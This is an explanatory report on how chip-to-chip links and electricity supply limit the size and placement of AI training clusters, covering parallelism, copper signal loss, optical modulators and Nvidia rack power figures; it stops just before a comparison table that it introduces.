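# How Chip Links and Power Supply Shape the Size and Location of AI Training Clusters

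## What is an AI training cluster, and how do its chips exchange data?

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to compute the numerical values, called parameters or weights, with which an AI model performs well. Most of the arithmetic happens in specialized chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a modern language model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, according to Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*.

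The chips in an AI training cluster need each other's results many times a second, and the links between them get slower with distance. The chips also need electricity, and the largest clusters use as much as a city. These two needs largely explain how large clusters are and where companies build them.

### From the chip to the campus

Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs), according to NVIDIA's specification. The GPUs sit in 18 server trays of four each, calculated from the 200 petaFLOPS per tray listed by the technology reseller WWT and Nvidia's figure of 50 petaFLOPS per GPU (a petaFLOPS is 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second). Nine more trays hold the switches that pass data between GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A rack of the previous generation, Blackwell,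 is a little over 2 metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor, according to the research institute Epoch AI in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and more than 5,000 copper cables connect the GPUs inside it.

Racks fill a building, and several buildings make a campus. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometres. SemiAnalysis described each building in a cluster of H100s, the Nvidia chips that came before Blackwell, as an "island" with high bandwidth inside and less bandwidth to its neighbours. This design limited costs, because each additional layer of switches needs more optical equipment. At the largest scale, dedicated fibre connects campuses hundreds of kilometres apart so that they can run one workload.

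Network engineers and chip makers often state bandwidth differently. Network engineers count bits per second, in gigabits (Gb/s) or terabits (Tb/s), and build links from parallel lanes, so eight lanes of 200 Gb/s make a 1.6 Tb/s link. Chip makers often count bytes, which are eight bits each, and add both directions together. Nvidia's figure of 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) per GPU for NVLink, its link within the rack, therefore means 12 Tb/s each way. Many descriptions still give 3.6 TB/s because Nvidia lowered the figure only recently, as Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The same revision raised the bandwidth leaving the rack from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

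The table compares the levels. Its delays are based on a signal speed of 200,000 km/s, about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and exclude the time that switches add.

| Level | Typical distance | Signal delay, one way | Bandwidth per accelerator, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server tray (4 GPUs) | under 1 m | under 5 nanoseconds | 12 Tb/s |
| Rack (72 GPUs) | about 2 m | 10 nanoseconds | 12 Tb/s |
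| Building | 200 m | 1 microsecond | about 1.6 Tb/s |
| Campus | 2 km | 10 microseconds | 1.6 Tb/s or less |
| Group of campuses | 500 km | 2.5 milliseconds | varies, far lower |

### One training step

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer mostly multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. Training repeats a cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of text through the layers, and each layer produces intermediate results called activations. The loss then measures how far the model's predictions were from the actual text. In the backward pass, the accelerators go through the layers in reverse and compute a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, in the weight update, they move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next batch begins.

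Training a large model requires many chips that exchange data, because the model does not fit in one chip's memory. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, calculate the memory needed for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. During training, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, for the weight, its gradient and some running statistics. That comes to 6.5 TB, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. If a fifth of that memory is kept free for other uses, storing the model takes at least 102 chips.

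Time is the harder limit. The arithmetic for training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The number of chips needed is C divided by the work that one chip completes in the time available. For 15.6 trillion tokens and a 60-day run, with H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, Xu and colleagues get 18,478 chips. Meta in fact used more than 16,000. A single H100 with enough memory would need about 3,000 years.

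### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers divide the work along four lines, usually several at once, and each one puts a different load on the network.

**Tensor parallelism** divides the matrices of a single layer among several chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's output, and none can continue until they have added their parts together. They do this through an all-reduce, which leaves every chip with the complete sum. For Llama 3.1, Xu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 tokens produce 268 megabytes (MB) of activations, and that each of eight chips passing data around a ring must send about 470 MB. To finish in one to two milliseconds, each chip needs 235 to 470 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction. The chips repeat this exchange several times in each of the model's 126 layers.

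**Expert parallelism** is used in mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different accelerators, so tokens travel to their experts and back. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses eight of 256 experts per token. Xu and colleagues estimate that a chip sending out 512 tokens needs 117 to 235 GB/s to complete the round trip in 0.5 to 1 millisecond. The traffic is uneven because popular experts receive more tokens. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that this communication can take 47% of the forward pass even over links of 7.2 Tb/s.

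**Pipeline parallelism** assigns different layers to different groups of accelerators. Each group sends its activations only to the next group. In the Llama example, the same 268 MB crosses the network once at each boundary between groups, instead of repeatedly inside every layer. The next group still sits idle if the data arrives late.

**Data parallelism** copies the whole model, and each copy, or replica, processes its own share of the batch. After the backward pass, the replicas average their gradients so that they all make the same update. This exchange involves a lot of data because its volume depends on the number of parameters, but it happens only once per step and can partly overlap with computation.

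A tutorial at the chip-design conference Hot Chips (2025), organised by AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, describes how Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2021, combined these. It used tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs in each server and pipeline parallelism across 35 servers, with three layers per server. One replica therefore took 280 GPUs, and twelve replicas took 3,360. With gradients of two bytes each, every GPU had to send roughly 7 GB per step to average them with the other replicas. At 10 GB/s this takes about 0.7 seconds, compared with 44.4 seconds for the whole step. Faster chips shorten the step and leave less time for this exchange, but here it needed only a small fraction of the time available.

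The tutorial also estimates what each method needs on late-2026 hardware. Tensor parallelism needs 1.8 TB/s in each direction and a delay under one microsecond. Pipeline parallelism can use an ordinary cluster network at about 200 GB/s. Data parallelism needs between little more than 10 GB/s and 200 GB/s and tolerates delays of up to milliseconds, so it best suits splitting a run between distant sites. Expert parallelism should ideally stay on the fastest links, but it does not always do so. When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, it spread each group of 64 accelerators over eight servers, and the traffic between servers went over the slower cluster network.

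### Scale-up, scale-out and long-distance networks

A cluster has more than one network because some traffic needs faster links than the rest. The scale-up network joins tens to hundreds of accelerators so closely that they act almost as one machine. The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster, usually over Ethernet or a similar technology called InfiniBand.

Bernadskiy and colleagues describe a scale-up network that connects fewer than 1,024 GPUs, with a latency (delay) of 100 to 250 nanoseconds and more than 12.8 Tb/s per GPU. Their scale-out network connects over 100,000 GPUs, with a latency of 2 to 10 microseconds and 1.6 Tb/s per GPU. They work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links for scale-up networks, but the Hot Chips tutorial shows a similar gap in bandwidth, with 1.8 TB/s for scale-up and 0.2 TB/s for scale-out. In Nvidia's revised specification for Vera Rubin, scale-up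 bandwidth is a little under seven times scale-out bandwidth, and at 12 Tb/s it is slightly below Bernadskiy and colleagues' 12.8 Tb/s threshold.

Scale-up and scale-out links also differ in the energy they use to move each bit, measured in picojoules (pJ/bit). A link that uses 1 pJ/bit draws one watt when it carries 1 Tb/s. Bernadskiy and colleagues give less than 5 pJ/bit for scale-up and 16 pJ/bit for scale-out. The scale-up figure is especially important because that network carries so much data. At 14.4 Tb/s per GPU, 5 pJ/bit amounts to 72 watts per GPU, and 20 pJ/bit would amount to 288 watts.

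Scale-up networks have grown quickly. NVIDIA lists 900 GB/s per GPU in groups of eight for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 1,800 GB/s per GPU in groups of up to 72 for Blackwell. Most scale-up networks still fit in one rack because copper cables reach only a metre or so at these speeds. They can exceed the limit of 1,024 chips, however. Xu and colleagues define a scale-up network by the bandwidth and delay it can sustain for a given workload, whatever its size, and they include Google's Ironwood TPU system, which has 9,216 chips. Ironwood reaches this size with a different layout, in which each chip has direct links only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so a message to a distant chip makes many hops.

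In one simulation, making the fast network bigger brought diminishing returns. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) modelled a DeepSeek model on 256 GPUs and measured how much of the communication overlapped with computing and so added no time. The share was 53% with scale-up groups of four GPUs. It rose to 79% with groups of 32 and faster links throughout, but only to 81% with groups of 128 and links twice as fast as those in the 32-GPU setup.

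The industry has begun to call the long-distance network between campuses "scale-across", and Semiconductor Engineering's *Scale Up, Scale Out Get a New Partner* treats it as a third category. A signal takes 2.5 milliseconds just to travel 500 km, ten thousand times the upper latency that Bernadskiy and colleagues give for scale-up. Better equipment cannot remove that delay, so chips training a model across campuses have to exchange data less often or do other computation while they wait.

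### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

This section has so far described pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. All accelerators take part in the same step, so a slow data exchange between any of them can delay the rest.

Developers then commonly train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Large systems often use separate groups of machines for writing and training. Inference workers write the answers, and trainers compute the updates to the model's weights. The updated weights must then go back to the inference workers. They are larger than the answers, and *RollArt* (2025) identifies them as the main traffic between the two groups.

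How long it takes to send a model's weights depends almost entirely on the link. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports sending 27 GB of weights over NVLink in 0.019 seconds, less than 0.2% of a training step. It estimates that the same transfer would take about one second at 30 GB/s, compared with 11 seconds of writing. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run across distant locations where sending 62 GB of weights over commodity connections took 14 minutes per round.

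There are two ways to reduce the problem. The inference workers can keep writing with slightly outdated weights until the new ones arrive, as *RollArt* recommends, or the trainers can send less data. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights do not change from one step to the next in the workers' 16-bit format, because reinforcement learning adjusts them so little that rounding erases the change. Sending only the changed values cut traffic more than a hundredfold and gave the workers exactly the same weights. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar reduction, up to about a hundredfold after compression.

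Inside the inference group, by contrast, delay matters far more than bandwidth, because a model writes one token at a time and each token's activations are only 33 kilobytes for Llama 3.1. Xu and colleagues calculate that if a token should take 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication may use a tenth of that, each exchange within a layer has 4 to 10 microseconds. Reinforcement learning can put its two groups of machines far apart more easily than pretraining can spread out, but each copy of the model that writes answers still needs a low-delay scale-up network.

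### Measures for a whole site

A site's size is usually given in megawatts (MW), but the figure can refer to different measures of power. One is IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates it by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, then adding 14% for other computing equipment. By this method, a thousand Blackwell racks at 120 kilowatts each, containing 72,000 GPUs in total, come to about 137 MW of IT power.

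A site also needs power for cooling and to cover electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, so the same thousand racks need a site of 164 or 192 MW. Companies tend to publish their yearly average PUE, which is lower than the peak because most days are cooler than the hottest one; Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Actual consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. A site drawing one gigawatt (1,000 MW) uses as much electricity as about a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

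Computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, which is 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A Rubin GPU, at 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, counts as 8.8 H100e, and a full Vera Rubin rack as about 637. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, so two sites with the same H100e can differ greatly in memory and in the links between their chips, and therefore in how large a model they can train efficiently.

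## How far can copper links reach?

At the data speeds AI accelerators use today, a plain copper cable works up to a length of about one metre. Optical fibre reaches much further but costs more and uses more energy, so designers put as many accelerators as they can within that metre. This is one of the main reasons a single rack now draws more electricity than a hundred homes.

### Why the signal fades

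A copper link sends data as a rapidly changing voltage. Two effects weaken the signal along the way, and both get worse as the voltage changes faster.

The skin effect comes from the wire itself. A steady current flows through a wire's whole cross-section, but an alternating current creates a changing magnetic field that pushes the current towards the surface. It flows mostly within a depth of

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

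where ρ is the resistivity of the metal, f the frequency and μ the magnetic permeability. In copper this depth is about 2 micrometres at 1 gigahertz (GHz) and 0.3 micrometres at 50 GHz. The current has less metal to flow through, so resistance rises with the square root of the frequency.

Dielectric loss happens in the insulation around the wire, or in the circuit board around a copper trace. The signal's electric field pulls the charges in that material back and forth, which turns some of the signal's energy into heat. This loss is proportional to frequency, so it grows faster than the skin-effect loss and becomes comparable to it at high speeds. The two losses add up to roughly a√f + bf per metre, where f is the frequency and a and b depend on the cable.

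Engineers measure the total as insertion loss, in decibels (dB):

loss = 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(power in / power out)

A loss of 3 dB leaves half the power, 10 dB leaves a tenth and 20 dB a hundredth. The losses of the boards, connectors and cable along a link add up, so engineers can treat the total as a budget.

The frequency depends on the lane rate. Modern lanes use four voltage levels, a scheme called PAM4, so each symbol carries two bits. A 200 Gb/s lane therefore sends 100 billion symbols per second. The fastest pattern alternates between high and low at every symbol, so a full cycle takes two symbols and the frequency is 50 GHz. Doubling the lane rate while keeping PAM4 doubles the frequency to 100 GHz. The industry also calls 200 Gb/s lanes 224 Gb/s, a raw rate that leaves room for error correction.

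Designers could instead keep the same frequency and use more voltage levels. To double the bits per symbol from two to four, they would need 16 levels rather than four. The gaps between levels would shrink to a fifth of their size, so much weaker noise could turn one level into another. The link would have to give up about 14 dB of its budget to compensate.

### A worked loss budget

The boards at each end can lose as much signal as the cable. In a link with a pluggable optical module, the signal loses about 22 dB between the processor and the module at the edge of the board, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026). Only 0.6% of the power arrives. The module then rebuilds the signal. A passive copper cable has no electronics to do this, so its loss budget must cover both boards as well as the cable. Two such boards would lose 44 dB, leaving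 one part in 25,000 of the original power.

Suppose a receiver can recover a signal after a loss of 40 dB. Those two boards alone would use up that allowance, leaving none for the cable. Now suppose better routes on the boards cut the loss to 10 dB at each end. Suppose also that the cable loses 20 dB per metre at 50 GHz, 12 dB from the skin effect and 8 dB from the insulation. These are round numbers for illustration. The table shows how the reach changes with the lane rate if the losses at the ends grow in the same proportion as those in the cable.

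| | 100 Gb/s lane | 200 Gb/s lane | 400 Gb/s lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 25 GHz | 50 GHz | 100 GHz |
| Loss at the two ends | 12.5 dB | 20 dB | 33 dB |
| Budget left for the cable | 27.5 dB | 20 dB | 7 dB |
| Cable loss per metre | 12.5 dB | 20 dB | 33 dB |
| Reach | 2.2 m | 1 m | 0.2 m |

The assumptions were chosen to give a reach of one metre at 200 Gb/s, but the other two results follow from the physics. Going from 200 to 400 Gb/s cuts the reach by much more than half, because the cable loses more signal per metre and the boards use more of the loss budget, leaving less for the cable.

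Bernadskiy and colleagues put the reach of passive copper cable at about one metre for 224 Gb/s lanes and expect tens of centimetres at 448 Gb/s. Kohli and Teissier give just under a metre at 200 Gb/s. Laser Focus World's *AI drives optical interconnect adoption for scalable GPU communication*, written by two investors at TDK Ventures, gives one to two metres. The exact reach depends on the cable's thickness and on how much signal is lost in the circuit boards.

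### Why lane rates keep rising

Using more lanes at a lower speed would extend the reach of copper links, but the chip and the rack lack the space for them. Link circuits sit along the edge of a processor, where they compete with memory chips for space. In the GPU package that Bernadskiy and colleagues describe, memory takes up two of the four sides. As a package gets larger, its arithmetic capacity grows with its area, but the room for links grows only with its perimeter. Each lane also needs its own wires, and Kohli and Teissier argue that space for cables inside the rack ultimately limits how much data copper can carry.

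Nvidia has found a way to send more data over each wire without raising the frequency. A Blackwell GPU's scale-up links carry 7.2 Tb/s in each direction, using 36 lanes of 200 Gb/s each way. Each lane has its own pair of wires, so each GPU needs 72 pairs. In *Nvidia*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe a later GPU, Rubin Ultra, that also uses 72 pairs but sends data both ways over each pair at the same time. This doubles the bandwidth to 14.4 Tb/s in each direction. The circuits at each end must subtract their own outgoing signal to recover the incoming one, which is harder when the incoming signal is weak.

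This method can double a pair's capacity only once. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia has been unable to raise lane speed to 448 Gb/s in one direction for Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra. They say the main difficulties with such lanes are reach, power and space at the edge of the chip.

### How engineers stretch copper

**Equalization** corrects the signal at the ends of the link. High frequencies fade more than low ones, so sharp changes in voltage smear out and each symbol spills into the next. The transmitter boosts the high frequencies in advance. The receiver boosts them again and subtracts what remains of earlier symbols. The receiver's boost also amplifies noise at those frequencies, so equalization cannot recover a signal that is too weak.

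Equalization uses most of the energy in a passive copper link, whose cable needs no power. Kohli and Teissier estimate that a one-metre link at 200 Gb/s uses 5 pJ/bit, of which about 4 pJ/bit goes to signal processing. Just moving data from the processor to the edge of its board takes around 3.5 pJ/bit.

A flyover cable carries the signal above the circuit board instead of through a copper trace. A good cable loses less of the signal than a trace of the same length, so the signal arrives stronger and needs less equalization. Co-packaged copper attaches the cable directly to the processor's package, so the signal hardly touches the board. Neither method needs powered electronics.

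Designers also shorten the traces. In Nvidia's LPX rack, which uses chips designed by the start-up Groq to run trained models, each tray carries eight chips on top of the circuit board and eight underneath. This shortens the paths between them, according to Patel and colleagues, although the board still has to meet a very high specification.

**Active copper cables** have chips at their ends. Some only amplify the signal and its noise. Others, called retimers, read the bits and send out a clean copy, which gives the next stretch of copper a fresh loss budget. Kohli and Teissier put the extra energy at 1.1 pJ/bit for a reach of three metres at 200 Gb/s. A passive link uses 5 pJ/bit, so the total is about 6.1 pJ/bit.

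Three metres is enough to reach a neighbouring rack, and the extra energy is small. In a Vera Rubin rack, where 72 GPUs each exchange 12 Tb/s with the switches in each direction, an extra 1.1 pJ/bit would add about 1.9 kilowatts (kW), roughly 1% of the rack's power. The larger obstacles are the cost of thousands of additional chips and the space for the cables, because an active cable carries no more data per lane than a passive one.

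Kohli and Teissier, who favour optical links based on small lasers, write that active copper cables typically use more energy than optical ones, but their figures support this only for some optical designs. They give 13.5 pJ/bit for an ordinary pluggable optical module and about 8 pJ/bit for current co-packaged optics, both above the 6.1 pJ/bit for active copper. The optical designs that would use less energy than active copper exist mostly as prototypes or estimates.

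Active copper cables reach further at lower lane rates. The LPX rack uses 100 Gb/s lanes, and Patel and colleagues report that these cables can link the chips in four such racks without optics.

**Cable-free backplanes** replace loose cables with fixed connections. In Nvidia's planned Kyber rack, the server blades and switches plug into a large circuit board between them, called a midplane. Heise online's *Kyber Rack* reports that this should shorten installation considerably. But a board trace loses more signal than a cable. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia uses flyover cables inside the switch blades, where the distance to the midplane is too long for traces, and that it is telling its suppliers to prepare for co-packaged copper.

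### The copper spine of the 72-GPU rack

Nvidia's Blackwell rack uses passive cables to connect all 72 GPUs to the switch trays. The cables form a vertical spine at the back of the rack. Each GPU has 72 pairs of wires, or 5,184 pairs in total, which fits the count of more than 5,000 cables. Kohli and Teissier give the cables' combined length as 3.2 km, so the average cable is only a little over 60 centimetres long.

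Optical links would have used far more power. Bernadskiy and colleagues recount that Nvidia said at its 2024 developer conference that pluggable optics would have needed 20 kW just to drive the spine. They compare this with the whole rack's budget of 120 kW. The 20 kW could run another 12 GPUs with their share of the rack's other equipment. In a site with a thousand racks, the total would be 20 MW.

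The figure is consistent with the links' known traffic and energy use. Traffic between the GPUs and the switches can reach 1,037 Tb/s, counting both directions. Pluggable optical modules would need about 17 kW to carry it, at the 16 pJ/bit that Bernadskiy and colleagues give. The copper links need about 5 kW in total, at 5 pJ/bit, and an optical version would still need most of that power to get the signal to its modules.

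Copper is also cheaper and more reliable than optics. Patel and colleagues describe an earlier concept that joined 576 Blackwell GPUs across several racks with pluggable optics, and they conclude that the modules made it too expensive. Lasers fail more often than copper connections and are sensitive to heat, according to Bernadskiy and colleagues, who sell optical links. Failures set training back because a broken link can force the accelerators to return to the last saved copy of the model.

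Patel and colleagues sum up Nvidia's approach as "copper where they can, and optics where they must". Nvidia applies it even to racks without GPUs. Its Vera ETL256 rack holds 256 CPUs in 32 trays, 16 above the switches and 16 below, so that no cable is much longer than the others. Such a dense rack needs liquid cooling, but Patel and colleagues estimate that the savings from copper exceed the extra cost of cooling.

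### Short cables and dense racks

A passive copper scale-up network has to fit into a space about as large as its longest cable. To add GPUs, designers must pack them more tightly, which concentrates the heat. Bernadskiy and colleagues argue that copper therefore moves costs from the links to power delivery and cooling. An eight-GPU scale-up group, as in Nvidia's Hopper generation, fitted in one server, so operators could leave space between servers if a building could not cool a full rack. But they cannot spread out a 72-GPU group wired with one-metre cables.

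Huawei's CloudMatrix system instead uses pluggable optical modules to join up to 384 accelerators in one scale-up network. The accelerators can stand further apart than with copper links, but the optical links use more power.

The need to keep cables short explains only part of the growth in power per rack. The table compares three generations of Nvidia racks. Power per GPU is the rack's total power divided by its number of GPUs, so it includes the power used by CPUs and switches.

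| Rack | GPUs | Power per rack | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 72 | about 120 kW | 1.7 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 156–227 kW | 2.2–3.2 kW |
| Kyber, as announced in 2025 | 144 | up to 600 kW | 4.2 kW |

Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks both have 72 GPUs, so the entire increase in rack power between them comes from chips that use more power. The limited reach of copper explains only why operators cannot spread those chips over more racks. From Blackwell to Kyber, rack power rises fivefold because the number of GPUs doubles and power per GPU rises by a factor of 2.5.

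The Vera Rubin figures depend on how hard the operator runs the rack. Nvidia's October 2026 datasheet lists three operating profiles of 156, 187 and 227 kW, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026). Other sources are consistent with both ends of this range. Supermicro, which builds such racks, describes cooling equipment sized for 227 kW per rack in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Nvidia lists 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW site in the lowest profile, or 2.5 kW per GPU across the whole site. That leaves a plausible margin for cooling and other equipment above the 2.2 kW per GPU drawn by the rack.

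Racks for 40,000 GPUs would draw about 87 MW in the lowest profile and 126 MW in the highest, so an operator with a fixed supply of electricity can install more GPUs by running each one more slowly.

### How much power will a Kyber rack use?

Nvidia showed a mock-up of Kyber in March 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* put its power at up to 600 kW. At the time, Nvidia called the system NVL576 because each of its 144 GPUs contains four compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The company now uses that name for a different system, which joins eight smaller racks of 72 GPUs each.

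The design has since changed. Patel and colleagues describe a March 2026 version with 36 server blades of four GPUs each, instead of the first prototype's 72 blades of two. The total is still 144 GPUs, but Nvidia did not restate the power figure when it showed the new version.

A rough estimate suggests that 600 kW is still realistic. If each GPU used as much power as in a Vera Rubin rack, 144 of them would need 312 to 454 kW. But a Rubin Ultra GPU has four compute dies, twice as many as a Rubin GPU. If power scaled with the number of dies, the rack would need 624 to 908 kW. To stay at 600 kW, each die would have to use slightly less power than it does in Vera Rubin's lowest-power profile.

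Kyber may also arrive later than planned. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that the rack had slipped from 2027 to 2028 because the midplane was too difficult to manufacture, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. The rack's two midplanes together have to carry 10,368 pairs of wires, 72 for each GPU. Nvidia had also considered joining two current racks with copper to get a similar system, but dropped the plan after customers objected to the "odd design and heavy operational burden".

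Nvidia has not confirmed the delay. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that the company said its roadmap was intact, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised large volumes of Vera Rubin machines but did not address the rumoured Kyber delay. In December 2026, Voltgrid News still gave the second half of 2027 as the date on Nvidia's roadmap. Until Kyber ships, Nvidia's largest all-copper group remains 72 GPUs.

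## How do optical links work, and what do they cost in power and reliability?

An optical link converts an electrical signal into pulses of light, sends them through a glass fibre and converts them back at the far end. The fibre uses no power and loses very little light, even over kilometres. Nearly all the energy use, cost and failures come from the converters at the two ends, so designers mostly argue about how to build them and how close to the chip to put them.

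### The path of one bit

When a GPU sends data over a 200 Gb/s lane through a pluggable optical module, the data arrives at the edge of the processor on hundreds of slow connections of about 4 Gb/s each, according to Kohli and Teissier. A serializer circuit combines about 50 of these connections into one fast lane and encodes the bits in the four voltage levels of PAM4.

The signal then crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of circuit board or cable to the module at the front of the tray, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). It arrives weak and smeared, so a digital signal processor (DSP) in the module works out which of the four levels each symbol had and sends on a clean copy. A driver circuit amplifies this copy and applies it to the modulator. A laser shines a steady beam into the modulator, which transfers the data to the light by dimming the beam to one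 of four brightness levels for each symbol.

Kohli and Teissier put the loss in single-mode fibre, the type used for long distances, below 0.3 dB per kilometre, so about 97% of the light is left after 500 metres. The copper cable in the loss budget above loses 99% of its signal in one metre. Copper loses more signal at higher data rates because they require higher frequencies. In fibre, the data is carried by light that already oscillates about 229 trillion times a second, at a wavelength of 1,310 nanometres. Data at 50 GHz changes that frequency by only 0.02%, so the glass absorbs no more of a fast signal than of a slow one.

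At the far end, a photodetector produces a tiny current that rises and falls with the brightness of the light. An amplifier turns the current into a voltage, and a second DSP recovers the symbols. The signal crosses another board to the receiving chip, which corrects any remaining errors and spreads the bits over slow wires again.

The DSP accounts for about half the power used by some 800 Gb/s modules, according to Patel and colleagues. They calculate that the DSPs in the scale-out network of an 18,000-GPU Blackwell cluster draw 480 kW. DSPs also add delay. Most newer designs therefore try to do without them.

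### Two kinds of modulator

A **Mach-Zehnder modulator** splits the laser beam into two paths and joins them again. A voltage on one path changes the refractive index of the material, and with it the speed of the light. If the two waves meet in step, they add up to full brightness. If one lags by half a wavelength, they cancel. The share of the light that comes out is

cos²(Δφ / 2), with Δφ = 2π × Δn × L / λ

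where Δφ is the lag between the waves, Δn the change in refractive index, L the length of the path and λ the wavelength. In silicon, the voltages that fast electronics can supply change the index by only about 0.0001. To go from bright to dark, the path must then be λ / (2Δn), or about 6.5 millimetres long. A chip that needs dozens of lanes has little room for devices of that size.

A **ring modulator** does the same job with a loop of silicon about ten micrometres across. Light in a neighbouring channel leaks into the ring. When a whole number of wavelengths fits around the loop, the ring traps the light and little of it continues down the channel. A small voltage changes the ring's refractive index, which shifts the ring off this resonance and lets the light pass. A tiny change is enough because the light circles the ring many times.

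Rings are sensitive to heat because temperature also changes the refractive index. In silicon, the resonance drifts by roughly 10 GHz per degree. Yi and Wilkerson (2026) warn in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* that changes of a few degrees already matter for such devices. The temperature of a ring next to a processor swings by more than that whenever the workload changes. Each ring therefore needs a small heater and a control circuit to keep it tuned to its laser. Nvidia still chose rings for its co-packaged switches, according to *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* (Shainer, 2025).

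### Several colours in one fibre

Light of different wavelengths can share a fibre without interfering. This is called wavelength-division multiplexing, and rings suit it well because each one acts on a single wavelength. A designer can place a row of rings along one channel and tune each to a different wavelength, so that each encodes a separate data stream. Filters at the far end separate the wavelengths.

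Lightmatter's design, which Bernadskiy and colleagues describe, sends up to 16 colours of light through one fibre. Each colour carries 112 Gb/s, so a fibre can carry 1.79 Tb/s, eight times as much as a fibre with a single 224 Gb/s signal. A GPU that sends 14.4 Tb/s would need 72 outgoing fibres if each carried one 200 Gb/s signal, but only nine if each carried 16 colours with 100 Gb/s of usable data per colour.

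The drawbacks are a more complicated light source, which must produce every wavelength accurately, and a control circuit for every ring. Kohli and Teissier add that one faulty ring can disturb the others on its channel.

### Lasers on the chip or outside it

Silicon does not emit light efficiently, so a silicon modulator needs a laser made of another material. Pluggable modules contain their own lasers. Co-packaged designs usually bring the light in through a fibre from a separate laser module, which lets a technician replace the laser and keeps it away from the hot processor.

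A vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser (VCSEL) is a tiny laser that shines straight up from the surface of its chip. It needs no modulator because the data signal varies its brightness directly. Manufacturers have used VCSELs in pluggable modules for 25 years. Their light spreads over a wider band of wavelengths than light from the lasers in silicon systems, and in ordinary fibre it also takes several paths of different lengths. Both effects make neighbouring symbols overlap, which limits the reach at 100 Gb/s to about 150 metres, ample for a row of racks but too short for a campus.

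Kohli and Teissier propose replacing a few fast VCSELs with arrays of many slow ones. A lane of 32 Gb/s can use two brightness levels instead of four, which are much easier to tell apart, so it needs neither a DSP nor heavy error correction. They estimate that a whole link would use 0.75 pJ/bit. The nearest demonstration they cite used 1.54 pJ/bit with two brightness levels at about 64 Gb/s per lane, but its electronics were designed for four levels. The slow arrays also need fibre with many cores, which is still expensive.

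Microsoft went further in the same direction by demonstrating a module that uses microscopic LEDs. The module uses 3.6 pJ/bit, or about 7 pJ/bit with the circuits in the host chip. The light is hard to focus into a fibre and spreads quickly, so the link reaches only 20 to 30 metres. Kohli and Teissier calculate that 3.2 Tb/s would require about 2,500 LEDs.

### Where to put the converter

A conventional pluggable module sits at the front of the tray and has a DSP. A **linear pluggable module** has the same shape but no DSP, so the circuits in the switch or GPU must drive the light directly and correct the signal over the whole path. These modules save power but have not been widely adopted, according to Patel and colleagues, and each host and module must be carefully matched.

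**Co-packaged optics** put the converter, or optical engine, beside the chip in the same package. This shortens the electrical path from tens of centimetres to tens of millimetres. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* gives the loss on that path as about 4 dB, compared with up to 22 dB for a pluggable module. At 4 dB, about 40% of the signal power gets through, so the optics no longer need a DSP.

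**3D-stacked optics** sit underneath the processor. In the Lightmatter design, the electrical path is shorter than 0.1 millimetres. The links can also leave from anywhere on the chip, so they no longer take up space along its edge that memory could use.

The table compares the four designs. Both energy columns include the electrical circuits in the host chip. The density column, from Bernadskiy and colleagues, gives bandwidth per square millimetre of board or package.

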